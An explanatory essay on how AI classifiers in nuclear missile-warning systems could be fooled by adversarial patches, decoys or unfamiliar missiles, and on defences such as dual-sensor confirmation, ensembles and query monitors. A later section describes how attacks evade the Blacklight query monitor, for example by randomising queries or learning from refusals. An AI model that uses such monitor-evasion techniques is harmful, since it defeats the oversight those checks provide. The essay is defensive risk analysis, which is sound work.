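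The most elaborate device, in *AdvDyn* (2026), is a panel of 24 tiles. Each tile can change how strongly it radiates heat without changing temperature, so the wearer or vehicle could switch patterns as the surroundings change.

Researchers have built these attacks and tested them with real cameras, so RAND's scepticism now looks too broad for infrared detection at close range. But the same papers describe serious obstacles. Sharp thermal patterns blur, temperatures drift, and heaters need a power supply. *Thermal Topology Collapse* concludes that no earlier method fully meets the requirements of a practical attack, which has to work on many different targets and keep working as they bend and move.

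Defenders have also had some success. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports a physical attack that existing defences failed to stop, and a new detector for it that reached an F1 score of up to 99 percent, which requires catching most attacks while raising few false alarms. The researchers designed the detector for their own attack, so the score is weak evidence of how well it would catch an unfamiliar one.

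Radar attacks remain mostly simulated. In November 2025, Lemeire and colleagues wrote that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack on a model that recognises targets in radar images. Their own study used simulated reflectors.

*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic simulation to test attacks on models that identify which kind of jamming a radar is facing. The researchers used each of nine models in turn to design small changes to the jamming signal, then tried those changes on the other eight. They designed the changes to survive timing errors, noise and shifts in the signal's phase. The changes succeeded 67 percent of the time on average, compared with 57 percent for the best earlier method. Success depended on how similar the models were. Changes designed on convolutional networks, which look for local patterns, fooled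 recurrent networks 77 percent of the time but transformers only 53 percent.

Xing and colleagues simulated both the signals and the receiver because real military recordings are classified. All nine models apparently learned from the same simulated signals, which makes it easier for an attack built against one model to work on another. Their result is a good reason to test real radars, but it is weak evidence that the attack would work on them.

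### Why a large rocket is hard to hide

A patch works by controlling how a solid surface looks. Sensors detect a missile in its boost phase mainly by its plume, a stream of hot gas with no solid surface to hold a patch.

The energy involved is enormous. The power that a rocket engine puts into its exhaust is roughly

*P* = ½*Fv*,

where *F* is the thrust and *v* is the speed of the exhaust. North Korea claims that a large solid-fuel motor it tested in 2022 produces 140 tonnes of thrust, or about 1.37 million newtons. With an exhaust speed of 2,500 metres a second, a reasonable figure for solid fuel, *P* comes to 1.7 billion watts, about the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor. Only part of the fuel's energy leaves the plume as infrared light, but the designers can't turn the engine down far without losing the thrust that lifts the missile. Physics Today's *Boost-phase defense against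 intercontinental ballistic missiles* treats the ease of tracking these bright plumes as one of the main attractions of trying to intercept missiles early.

Distance rules out fine patterns as well. Many warning satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, 1.2 million times as far away as the drone was when RAND's patches stopped working. A patch would have to be 1,200 kilometres wide to look as large from orbit as a one-metre patch looks from the drone's distance. Even if the satellite's telescope could make out details a thousand times finer than the drone's camera could, the patch would have to be more than a kilometre wide.

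### Which failures are plausible?

Making a missile invisible is the least likely result of an attack on a warning model. Detecting a hot spot is easier for the model than classifying it and assessing whether it matters. For those harder tasks, the model may rely on features such as speed, altitude and burn time, which a state can change by building a different missile.

Burn time varies widely among North Korea's missiles. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised February 2025) estimates about 170 seconds for the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, 289 seconds for the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 and 400 seconds for the larger Hwasong-17. Solid fuel makes a missile quicker to launch and easier to move, so North Korea had good reasons to adopt it other than fooling software. A model trained only on the older missiles might still have misjudged the Hwasong-18.

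Because a satellite looks at a launch repeatedly, a model that misses a missile at first may still detect it later. Suppose the satellite looks every ten seconds and the model has a 90 percent chance of missing the missile each time. During a 170-second burn it gets 17 looks. The chance that it misses on the first six, and so gives no alert in the first minute, is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. The chance that it misses on all 17 is only 17 percent. Even a one-minute delay matters, because a president may have less than ten minutes to decide.

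Like RAND's calculation, this assumes that errors are independent. Noise or a passing cloud might cause nearly independent errors. But if the model misses the missile because of its design, it may miss it on all 17 looks.

To cause a false alarm, an adversary has to add a signal, which is usually easier than removing one. Radars are vulnerable because they detect echoes, which an adversary can imitate, as PALLADIUM did in the 1960s to create ghost aircraft. Fooling an infrared satellite would require something about as hot and bright as a rocket, most obviously another rocket.

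The ratings below are inferences from physics and laboratory results, because no public record shows an adversary causing any of these failures in a warning model.

| Failure | What would have to happen | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| No infrared detection of a large missile | The adversary suppresses most of the plume's heat | Very low |
| Wrong label, such as a space launch or a different missile | The missile burns or flies unlike those in the training data | Moderate, but hard for the adversary to predict |
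| Late alert | The model needs more looks than usual to recognise the missile | Moderate |
| False track on a radar | Somebody transmits convincing false echoes | Moderate, depending on the radar |
| False launch alarm from a satellite | The adversary fires a real rocket or creates a similar source of heat | Possible, but expensive and easy to trace |

### Decoys

States had ways of confusing missile defences long before anyone attacked a neural network. The most common is the decoy, which works best after the engines have stopped and the warhead is coasting through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Without air to slow them, light balloons, spent rocket stages and scraps of insulation all follow the same path as the heavy warhead. According to the American Physical Society study, the atmosphere strips light decoys away only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes.

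Decoys are a much bigger problem for interception than for warning. An interceptor has to hit the warhead, while a warning system may only need to establish that missiles are coming. Satellites have already detected the launch. Decoys could still make an attack look larger than it is, or keep commanders from working out how many warheads to expect.

A good decoy is also harder to train against than an adversarial patch. A patch exploits the boundary that one model learned, so it may not work on a new one. If a decoy and a warhead look the same to a sensor, neither software nor a person can tell them apart using that sensor alone. Designers can make a decoy that resembles a warhead, or they can disguise the warhead as a decoy, for instance by putting it inside a balloon. Specialists call the second method antisimulation.

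Experts disagree about how hard it is to build countermeasures that work. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) argues that any country able to build a long-range missile and a warhead small enough to fit on it could also build effective countermeasures. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, a history from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives reasons for doubt. By 1978 the United States had spent $9.4 billion, in 2024 prices, on the programme that developed its countermeasures and new warhead vehicles. An early system for releasing chaff, clouds of metal strips that reflect radar, did not fully hide the warhead. According to one account of a Soviet test in 1961, radar operators could tell inflatable decoys from the real thing, a radar-reducing device failed to open, and new radar pulses defeated a jammer.

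In June 2024 North Korea said it had tested a missile with three warheads and a decoy, but the American Physical Society study concludes from South Korean video that the test probably failed. Designing a decoy on paper is evidently easier than making one work in space, much as RAND found with its patches.

Defences have had few realistic tests either. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019) found that no American intercept test in those years included realistic decoys. The physicists judged that no American system had proved effective against realistic long-range missile attacks. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the Missile Defense Agency disagreed, citing recent successful tests and a favourable report from the Pentagon's own tester.

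### The dispute over a 1997 flight test

The best-documented dispute about software that separates warheads from decoys concerns Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A) in June 1997. A rocket carried a Boeing infrared sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and several decoys. Afterwards, on the ground, software written by the contractor TRW extracted features from each object's signal and compared them with reference data, a list of the features each type of object should show. It then ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. TRW reported that the software ranked the mock warhead first.

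Nira Schwartz, an engineer TRW fired in 1996, was already suing the company over its claims about related software. She later added an allegation that TRW had misrepresented how the software performed in this test. *Missile Defense* (2002), a review by Congress's investigative agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes what the contractors had and hadn't shown.

The sensor had not cooled properly, and its noisy power supply made it detect objects that weren't there. TRW based its result on about a third of the signals and cut the reference data to match. Most of the signals it left out came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating, but some came from the last seconds. When TRW later analysed a few of those seconds, one decoy had begun to rise in the ranking, although the mock warhead stayed on top. GAO could not determine whether the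 remaining data would have changed which object ranked first.

Two outside groups examined the software. Nichols Research, a contractor that advised the project office, ran it on 48 simulated attacks, and it met Boeing's requirement in 45. But these attacks used simpler sets of decoys than the flight test did, and Nichols gave the software perfect information about what every object would look like. A second team, from federally funded laboratories, used some of the flight data and got essentially the same result as TRW. This team predicted that the software would succeed in a future intercept test if the objects deployed as expected. GAO concluded that neither group had definitively proved or disproved TRW's claim, because Nichols did not use the flight data and the second team relied on signals and reference data from the contractors.

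Suppose the software relies on expected signatures of 7 for a warhead and 3 for a decoy, on an invented brightness scale. If the enemy's warhead appears at 4 and its decoy at 6, the software will choose the decoy, even though the sensor measured both correctly and nobody tampered with the program.

A warning model has the same weakness with unfamiliar missiles, although it learns from examples rather than from a list of predicted features. An adversary wouldn't have needed a copy of TRW's software to exploit the weakness there. A warhead that American intelligence had described wrongly might have been enough, even if the adversary didn't know about the mistake.

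## Which defences make a blind spot harder to exploit?

The software in the 1997 flight test had one sensor and one list of expected signatures, so a wrong entry in the list could go unnoticed. Missile warning usually has a second check, because infrared satellites and ground radars detect the same launch by different physical means. This check, called dual phenomenology, is mainly meant to prevent false alarms. It does that well, but requiring both sensors to agree can help an attacker who wants to hide a missile.

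### Two sensors against false alarms

The United States deployed radars in the early 1960s that gave commanders about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, and added infrared satellites in the early 1970s (National Security Archive, 2019). A National Security Council study from around 1960 noted that commanders could recall bombers but not missiles, and called it essential never to launch missiles on a false warning. In 1979 the White House aide William Odom still thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack.

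Operators with two kinds of sensor can discount an alarm that appears on only one of them. Barrett explains in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that this check can't prevent errors that arise outside the sensors, such as those caused by a faulty computer chip in June 1980. It also can't prevent a false alarm when both sensors correctly detect a real rocket and people mistake it for an attack.

Other nuclear powers have relied on this check less. Podvig (1994) wrote that the Soviet Union never completed its radar network, so it could not apply the check strictly and depended more on its satellites. In 2025 the website Russian strategic nuclear forces reported that Russia seemed to be down to three warning satellites. China has built both kinds of sensor, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that it probably doesn't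 require the two to agree before a launch. They base this on Chinese journals and official texts, and admit that outsiders can't be very confident.

### Both sensors, or either one?

Suppose a satellite and a radar each detect 95 percent of attacks, and a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses. If a warning requires both to detect the attack, the system detects 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent, of attacks and misses 9.75 percent. If either is enough, the system misses only the attacks that both miss, which are 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, of the total. Requiring both therefore results in 39 times as many missed attacks.

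Accepting a warning from either sensor causes more false alarms than requiring both to agree. If each sensor hypothetically had a false alarm on 1 percent of days, a system that accepts either would have about seven a year, while one that requires both would have about one every 27 years.

War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes the same trade-off in satellites that detect nuclear explosions. Their software may wait for several sensors to agree before reporting an explosion. It then reports fewer real explosions, and the government has to buy more sensors to compensate. Insiders call this "the silent sensor syndrome".

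The stricter rule, which requires both sensors to confirm an attack, makes it easier to hide a missile, because the attacker only has to defeat the weaker sensor. A system that accepts either sensor would still detect 95 percent of attacks with the other one. But the stricter rule also makes it harder to cause a false alarm, because the attacker has to fool both sensors at once with something that burns like a rocket and returns a radar echo from the right place.

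Real warning centres seem to mix the two rules. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a redacted Strategic Command document from 2011, which newer rules may have replaced. The document requires "unambiguous" warning of attacks on North America, with dual phenomenology used to assess the threat. For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, commanders accept more false reports in return for speed. An attacker who defeated one sensor might therefore fail to hide a launch, but could still leave the president without confirmation for several of the few minutes available.

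A third kind of sensor would make the choice easier. If any two of three independent sensors are enough to confirm an attack, and each detects 95 percent of attacks, the system detects 99.3 percent and has a false alarm about once in nine years. If an attacker defeats one sensor, the other two still confirm about 90 percent of attacks. But a second infrared satellite doesn't count as a third kind of sensor. Two satellites that view a plume from different angles can locate it better, but if the same model classifies both views, it may misclassify an unfamiliar missile in both.

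### When both models make the same mistake

All of these figures assume independent errors. If each sensor misses a fraction *p* of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the fraction that both miss is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the sensors always miss together. With *p* at 0.05 and ρ at 0.3, the fraction of missiles that both miss is 0.0025 + 0.01425, or about 1.7 percent, nearly seven times the figure for independent errors. When the satellite's model misses a missile, the chance that the radar's model also misses it rises from 5 percent to about 34 percent.

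The table applies the same correlation to false alarms.

| Rule | Attacks detected, independent errors | Attacks detected, correlation 0.3 | Days with a false alarm, independent errors | Days with a false alarm, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must report | 90.25% | 91.7% | 0.01% | 0.31% |
| Either sensor is enough | 99.75% | 98.3% | 1.99% | 1.69% |

Correlation slightly improves detection under the stricter rule, because the sensors' successes also coincide more often. But it would increase false alarms from one every 27 years to about one every 11 months.

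The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns that two sources may not be fully independent unless analysts understand where the uncertainty in each comes from. An unnoticed assumption can cause errors in both.

Infrared and radar models trained on shared simulations could miss the same missiles. Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing this, so it has to be inferred from how the simulations work. Exhaust plumes and radar echoes are simulated separately, so an error in the exhaust temperature wouldn't affect the radar echo. But both simulations depend on when the engines stop and what path the missile follows. If intelligence agencies think a new missile burns for 300 seconds and it actually burns for 170, both warning models will be trained on the wrong trajectory and may fail to recognise the real launch. Their errors are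 therefore likely to be most correlated for the missiles the defender knows least about.

Defenders could reduce this risk by using separate simulators and, where agencies disagree, separate estimates of the missile, but it would be hard to check whether this had worked. If both models missed the same 1.7 percent of launches, developers would need about 180 test launches for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one joint miss. That is nearly three years of real launches worldwide, and most of those involve familiar missiles. Simulated tests would be a poor substitute if they relied on the same wrong assumption as the models.

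### The trouble with a single verdict

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one assessment. It can detect objects too faint for any one sensor to detect reliably, and it can keep working if a sensor fails. But Richter and Tom point out that a combined assessment may make it hard to trace a detection back to a particular kind of sensor. An operator who sees "95 percent confident" can't tell whether the satellite and radar data agree or whether a strong signal from one has outweighed the lack of a signal from the other. The alerts that the Pentagon asked companies for in September 2026 could have this problem. Richter and Tom describe an alternative in which a separate algorithm assesses the data from each kind of sensor, so operators can compare the results.

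Fusion can also take into account how easy each sensor is to fool. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (Kumar and Mehta, 2017) describes this approach in biometric systems, which identify people by physical traits. Fusion schemes that accounted for how secure each biometric system was resisted impostors better than ordinary schemes did. A false radar echo is easier to produce than a false rocket plume, so a warning system could demand more evidence for a radar track if no satellite had detected the launch. But it would then also demand more evidence for a real missile whose plume the satellite's model had missed.

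Zhang and colleagues use a fatal accident to show that a system with several sensors can still fail. On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have failed too.

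Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and accident investigators reported that the change would have prevented the collision. Zhang and colleagues recommend the same approach for military systems. A warning system that worked this way would keep tracking an object even if its model labelled it a fire in one scan and a missile in the next.

### Several models for one sensor

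A defender can also use an ensemble, which runs several models on the same data and combines their answers. Kumar and Mehta cite early work in which averaging several classifiers made them considerably harder to fool.

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. In the two-feature example, Rule B misses the missile with brightness 8 and burn time 2, but Rules A and C catch it, so a system that used all three could catch it. But all three miss the missile that the attacker dimmed to brightness 4.9, and combining them differently wouldn't help.

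An attacker who knows about an ensemble can look for changes that fool every member. In 2017 Warren He and colleagues tested three defences for image classifiers, each of which combined several weaker ones, and fooled all three with small changes to the images. Combining weak defences therefore doesn't guarantee a strong one. But the researchers knew exactly how the defences worked, which an adversary of a secret warning model would not, so they didn't test how well an ensemble would work if its members were secret.

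Zhang and colleagues tried keeping spare models in reserve. They split the training photos into three parts and trained a model on each, so that a defender could deploy one and replace it if somebody stole it. These models were weaker because each had learned from a third of the data. Under attack by someone who knew neither the data nor the architecture, they labelled 10 to 12 percent of photos correctly, compared with 18 percent for one model trained on all the data. An attacker with a perfect copy of that full model cut its accuracy to 8 percent. After a theft, switching to a reserve model might therefore gain the defender only two to four percentage points of accuracy.

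Splitting the data would probably do more harm in missile warning. If the defender has one real recording of a new missile, only one of the three models can learn from it, and the split would leave the other two with a blind spot.

### One decisive attempt or many tries?

A defender can make a system less predictable by having it choose among several models at random. Suppose a crafted missile can get past half of the models, and the system picks again for each missile. Each missile then has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection. If the attacker launches ten, the chance that all of them escape is about one in a thousand.

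A spammer who faces the same odds, sends ten messages and needs only one to get through would succeed 99.9 percent of the time. Randomness gives little protection against an attacker who loses little by failing and can try again, but it can be a strong defence against one who needs every missile to go unnoticed in a single attack. The system must choose a model separately for each missile. If it used one model all day, there would be a 50 percent chance that all ten missiles would escape detection.

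Random choices by the defender also make probing harder. Someone attacking a website can repeat a query hundreds of times and average the answers, but a state with ten test launches can't. If the randomness let the state read the model's usual response correctly only 60 percent of the time, each launch would yield at most 0.03 bits of information.

For the attack itself, though, choosing one model at random makes poor use of several models. If two models have different blind spots, a system that runs both will catch a missile that gets past only one, while a system that picks one at random will catch it half the time. The computing needed to run both is cheap compared with satellites. The main argument for a random choice is that accepting an alarm from either model could nearly double the number of false alarms.

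### Scrambling the data

Other defences alter the data before it reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues rearranged the pixels in each photo in a way that an attacker would find hard to copy. Attacks became much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model, because they depended on finer details than the model did. But the shuffling also broke up the patterns among neighbouring pixels that their type of network recognises, and accuracy on ordinary photos fell by 20 percent.

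The benefit would probably not carry over to a filter that reads a list of features, such as the Space Force's, because shuffling the list doesn't change the values in it. If an adversary has cut a missile's burn time to 4.9 to get past Rule B, the burn time will still be 4.9 wherever it appears in the list.

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) notes that attackers can also use some of their queries to find out how a system alters its data. This would be much harder for a state that had to launch a missile for each query.

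Software can look for signs of tampering instead, but subtle changes are hard to spot. Zhang and colleagues found that voice recordings with adversarial changes were much harder to tell from the originals than recordings with added static, lower volume or a lower sampling rate, which stood out clearly.

### Watching for a search

Attackers who look for blind spots by querying a model often submit many nearly identical inputs, and a defender can watch for this. Early monitors needed a record of which account sent each query. Blacklight, a monitor published in 2022, avoids this by computing a short fingerprint of every input and raising an alarm when too many recent fingerprints match.

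In their 2026 experiments, Liu and colleagues tested Blacklight against their own attack, DPAttack, and six others, with a limit of 100 queries per image. Blacklight caught five of the others every time, the sixth 95 percent of the time, and the ordinary versions of DPAttack more than three-quarters of the time. But when the researchers added random variation to the queries so that they no longer looked alike, Blacklight caught none of the attacks, and DPAttack fooled the model on 41 to 43 percent of images.

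Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had already got past Blacklight by a different route, using an attack that learned by trial and error how to search without setting off the monitor. An earlier attack, OARS, had used the monitor's refusals as feedback, since each refusal showed that a query was too similar to the others. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues then built a monitor that can give misleading answers instead of refusing, and it withstood OARS. They conclude that such defences are necessary but not sufficient, because attackers who adapt will eventually get round them, so the defences must adapt too.

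Missile tests should be much easier to monitor than computer queries, because a state can't launch a large rocket anonymously and there are few enough launches for analysts to study each one. Adding random variation would also hinder the state more than it hindered Liu and colleagues. With only a handful of launches, the state learns most by changing one feature at a time, which is the pattern an analyst would look for. But engineers developing a missile also tend to change one thing at a time, so the pattern alone wouldn't prove that the state was probing for blind spots.

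### Retraining after a probe

Once a defender notices a weakness, retraining the model can be quick. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a software update takes hours and that training the staff who use it takes weeks. Noticing the weakness could take much longer, because it depends on luck and on how often people check the model's output. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the contest over radar in the Second World War, when it mattered how fast each side noticed that the enemy had defeated its equipment and how fast it replaced that equipment.

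A nuclear warning system probably could not be updated within hours. According to Hayes, the 2011 instruction requires "strict control" of the system's design and procedures, with boards to review changes. This slows repairs, but for good reason. In Shaya's experiment with radar images, adding examples to fill most of a gap in the training data made the networks worse on the vehicles that were still missing, and a hurried update to a warning model could have the same effect.

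A second sensor can help developers find out what to fix. If the satellite and the radar each miss 5 percent of launches independently, exactly one of them will miss the launch in 9.5 percent of cases. Developers can learn from each of these cases which launch one model failed to recognise, so a system that requires both sensors to agree before raising an alarm should still record every disagreement. If the sensors' errors have a correlation of 0.3, disagreements fall to about 6.7 percent of launches, and the additional launches that both miss leave no record unless a third source reports them.

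### The price of silence

All of these defences work better if the adversary can't tell what the system detected. A government could therefore avoid visible reactions to foreign tests and decline to explain any reactions it can't avoid. It could also deliberately mislead an adversary, as the Soviet Union may have done when a U-2 disappeared from its tracking reports in 1956.

But deterrence depends partly on the adversary's belief that an attack would be detected. The National Security Archive's documents show that the Carter administration's Defense Department supported the option of launching missiles while under attack because it would "strengthen deterrence". In a later directive, President Reagan said that the United States should not rely on such a launch, but should leave Soviet planners very uncertain about how it would respond. That uncertainty would have deterred them only if they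 expected the United States to detect their missiles. A state that sees no reaction to a series of tests might wrongly conclude that it has found a blind spot.

People in the path of a missile also need a warning. Governments can't delay it to protect a secret, but they can leave out details that don't help anyone take shelter. In April 2023, for example, people in Hokkaido needed to know where and when a North Korean missile might land, but not that Japanese radar had lost track of it.

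Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley argue in War on the Rocks that the United States keeps too much warning data secret. They want satellites to broadcast reports of nuclear explosions openly so that mobile phones could show people where fallout was heading. Their proposal covers explosions, which an adversary can't routinely set off to test the warning system. Openly broadcasting every missile detection would be far riskier, because a state could launch a missile and see almost immediately whether the satellites had detected it.

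Hayes wants nuclear states to share their warning procedures, because adversaries who don't understand each other's terms and rules are more likely to misread an alarm. A government could explain how its officers confirm a launch and who joins the conference call without revealing what its sensors saw in any particular test. It would have to leave out details that would help an adversary, such as where its sensor coverage has gaps. The 2011 instruction gives a sensor network its best rating if it covers at least 75 percent of a threat area, so even a network with that rating could leave up to 25 percent uncovered.

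## Would a state risk an attack on a suspected blind spot?

Suppose a state has flown five test missiles of a new design and seen no sign that the other side's warning model recognised any of them. Its engineers may well suspect a blind spot, but its leaders would want much stronger evidence before relying on it in a nuclear attack, because they could not undo the attack if they were wrong.

### What five clean tests prove

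If every launch has the same chance *p* of escaping detection, all five escape with probability *p*⁵. The 95 percent lower confidence bound is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5 percent of the time. Solving *p*⁵ = 0.05 gives about 0.55, so the five tests can't rule out a model that detects 45 percent of these missiles. For *n* tests without a detection, the bound is 0.05 to the power of 1/*n*.

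| Clean tests | Lower bound for one missile | Chance that ten missiles all escape, at that bound | Years at ten tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 0.25% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 74% | 5% | 1 |
| 29 | 90% | 36% | 2.9 |
| 59 | 95% | 60% | 5.9 |
| 299 | 99% | 90% | 29.9 |

A disarming attack would take far more than ten missiles. The United States has 400 silos for long-range missiles, so an attacker might need 100 missiles even if each carried several warheads. For a 90 percent chance that all 100 escaped detection, each would need a 99.9 percent chance of escaping, and showing that to the same standard would take more than 2,800 tests without a detection. The attacker might accept a few detections, since commanders could mistake two or three tracks for a malfunction. But if each missile had a 95 percent chance of escaping, the chance that the model detected no more than two of the 100 would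 be only 12 percent.

These sums assume independent errors. Missiles of one design will probably tend to escape or fail together, which helps the attacker. Suppose the attacker starts out thinking that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* clean tests, the chance that the next *N* missiles all escape is then

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *N* + 1).

After five tests, the figure is 86 percent for one missile, 38 percent for ten and 6 percent for 100. In the extreme case where the model either always or never catches the design, a single test with perfect feedback would show whether it would catch every missile in the salvo or none.

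A test would show only whether the model misses launches like the test. A test missile usually goes up alone from a known range. In an attack, 100 hot spots would appear within minutes at missile sites the defender knows about, and an operator might notice the pattern even if the model labelled each one a fire. The defender may also have retrained the model since the last test. More tests of the same kind would not reduce either risk.

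The defender may have detected some of the test launches without visibly reacting. If it shows no reaction to half of the launches it detects, a launch will seem to escape with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. The 55 percent bound then applies to that expression, and the bound on *p* itself falls to about 10 percent. If the defender deliberately stays silent after every launch, five quiet tests are no evidence of a blind spot.

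### What would survive an undetected strike?

Even a perfect blind spot in a warning model would directly help an attacker with only one task, preventing a launch on warning. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists this as one of six things an attacker would have to achieve at once. The others are finding and sinking the missile submarines, finding and destroying the mobile launchers, destroying every silo, shooting down whatever was left, and overcoming the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

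Submarines on patrol are the hardest of these to deal with, because they can retaliate whether or not anyone detected the attack in advance. Fetter and Sankaran consider whether radar satellites could find submarines by the waves they make. A fast submarine near the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine travelling at five knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves.

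Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles in American silos would probably survive a first strike too.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that this ability to strike back, or second-strike capability, will largely determine how AI affects the risk of nuclear war. Governments that trust their forces to survive an attack have less reason to take risks with automation. By the same logic, a blind spot should matter most to a country that doubts its forces would survive and so depends on launching them before they are hit.

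### Does AI favour the hider or the seeker?

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that nuclear forces are becoming much easier to destroy. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. Their estimate doesn't contradict the simulations of Minuteman survival, which concern an attack on the United States.

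Lieber and Press also think nuclear forces are getting harder to hide. In 1991 the coalition fighting Iraq had enormous difficulty finding its mobile missiles, but the United States has since gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors. They add that for periods of the Cold War, American forces trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. They concede that a country can still protect its nuclear forces, though they expect weaker countries to struggle.

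Even by their silo figure, an attacker could not be sure of destroying every silo. If it aimed two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and the warheads failed independently, it could expect only two silos to survive, but its chance of destroying all 200 would be 13 percent.

Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, and that a country with a large lead in AI could afford fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors that nobody can afford now. This argument depends on a cost forecast and on rivals failing to catch up in time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay that predicts even faster progress in AI, still concludes that a large lead would not give an attacker enough certainty to strike first, partly because defenders can cheaply add camouflage and decoys.

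Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes the fullest case for the hider in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. He argues against the old military hope that enough sensors and computers will "lift the fog of war". Lin (2025), reviewing the book in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, explains that some of the data will be wrong, so an analyst needs a theory of which data to discount. That theory has to come from outside the data, since any data used to build it could also be wrong. Extra sensors also make the computation harder, because a program has to fit every new reading into one consistent picture. In the worst case, the work grows too fast for any computer to keep up.

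Lin notes that this result from computer science applies only to the worst case. Searching a real battlefield may be easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. So although nobody can guarantee that a search for hidden forces will succeed, it still could.

Geist also argues that a country hiding its forces knows them better than the enemy does and can test decoys and jamming against its own simulation of the enemy's sensors. AI would make this easier. Another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), describes what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines", which combine faked images, false radio signals and physical objects to fool AI classifiers. Geist expects states to protect their arsenals by distorting the other side's view of them.

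Some of the numbers in Fetter and Sankaran's article support Geist's argument. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a missile seen at a slant, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right 25 percent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 percent. Fetter and Sankaran also estimate that a program that mistook only one ordinary vehicle in 10,000 for a mobile launcher could produce about 100 false targets for every real one.

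Geist's argument is mostly about the search for submarines and mobile launchers, but in missile warning the attacker is the one hiding something. It knows its own missile, and it can test disguises on a surrogate model without the defender noticing. Geist's reasoning therefore makes an exploitable blind spot more plausible. But the attack would still fail unless the attacker also found the victim's submarines and mobile launchers on the day of the attack, and in that search the victim has the hider's advantages.

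### What a blind spot could do without disarming anyone

A state might still use a blind spot for something less than a disarming strike, most simply to delay warning of an attack. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a president would have 14 minutes to decide on a response after radar confirmed an attack with an ordinary ballistic warhead, but only two with a hypersonic glide vehicle, which flies too low for radar to detect until late. If the satellites' model had missed the launch, the president would have only those minutes of warning and one kind of sensor to rely on.

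Fetter and Sankaran suggest that the United States might respond to large numbers of glide vehicles by no longer requiring radar confirmation. It could instead rely on infrared satellites to detect the launch and then the hot vehicle as it glides. They think the two signals are different enough to count as separate evidence. However, models trained on the same mistaken intelligence could still miss both.

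Delay would also help an attacker that aimed at command centres. Backup aircraft and satellites make it very hard to silence a nuclear command permanently. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that an attacker could more realistically aim to stop decisions for minutes or hours while it hunts for the remaining forces. Submarines would survive this, but their crews might have to wait for orders.

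An adversary could also try to benefit from the defender's doubt alone. Fetter and Sankaran describe how a state might disable one part of an enemy's command system in a crisis and threaten, perhaps as a bluff, to disable the rest. Claiming to have found a blind spot might work the same way, although any convincing demonstration would show the defender what to fix.

Fetter and Sankaran judge that untested cyber weapons are unlikely to tempt a state into a first strike, but that a state already set on attacking might use them to improve its chances. The same seems likely for a suspected blind spot. It would be a poor reason to start a nuclear war, but a government that believed war was coming anyway might design its attack to exploit the blind spot.

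### Spies, hackers and drones

Probing with missiles is also a slow way to learn about a warning system, and a spy could save an adversary years of it. In November 2025 a federal judge in Los Angeles sentenced an engineer, Chenguang Gong, to 46 months in prison for stealing trade secrets. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*, Gong had copied more than 3,600 files from an employer in 2023, including blueprints for space-based infrared sensors that detect missile launches. Prosecutors did not allege in the announcement that the files had reached a foreign government. Such blueprints would help an adversary simulate the sensor, but a spy would need the model itself to learn how the software classifies what the sensor records.

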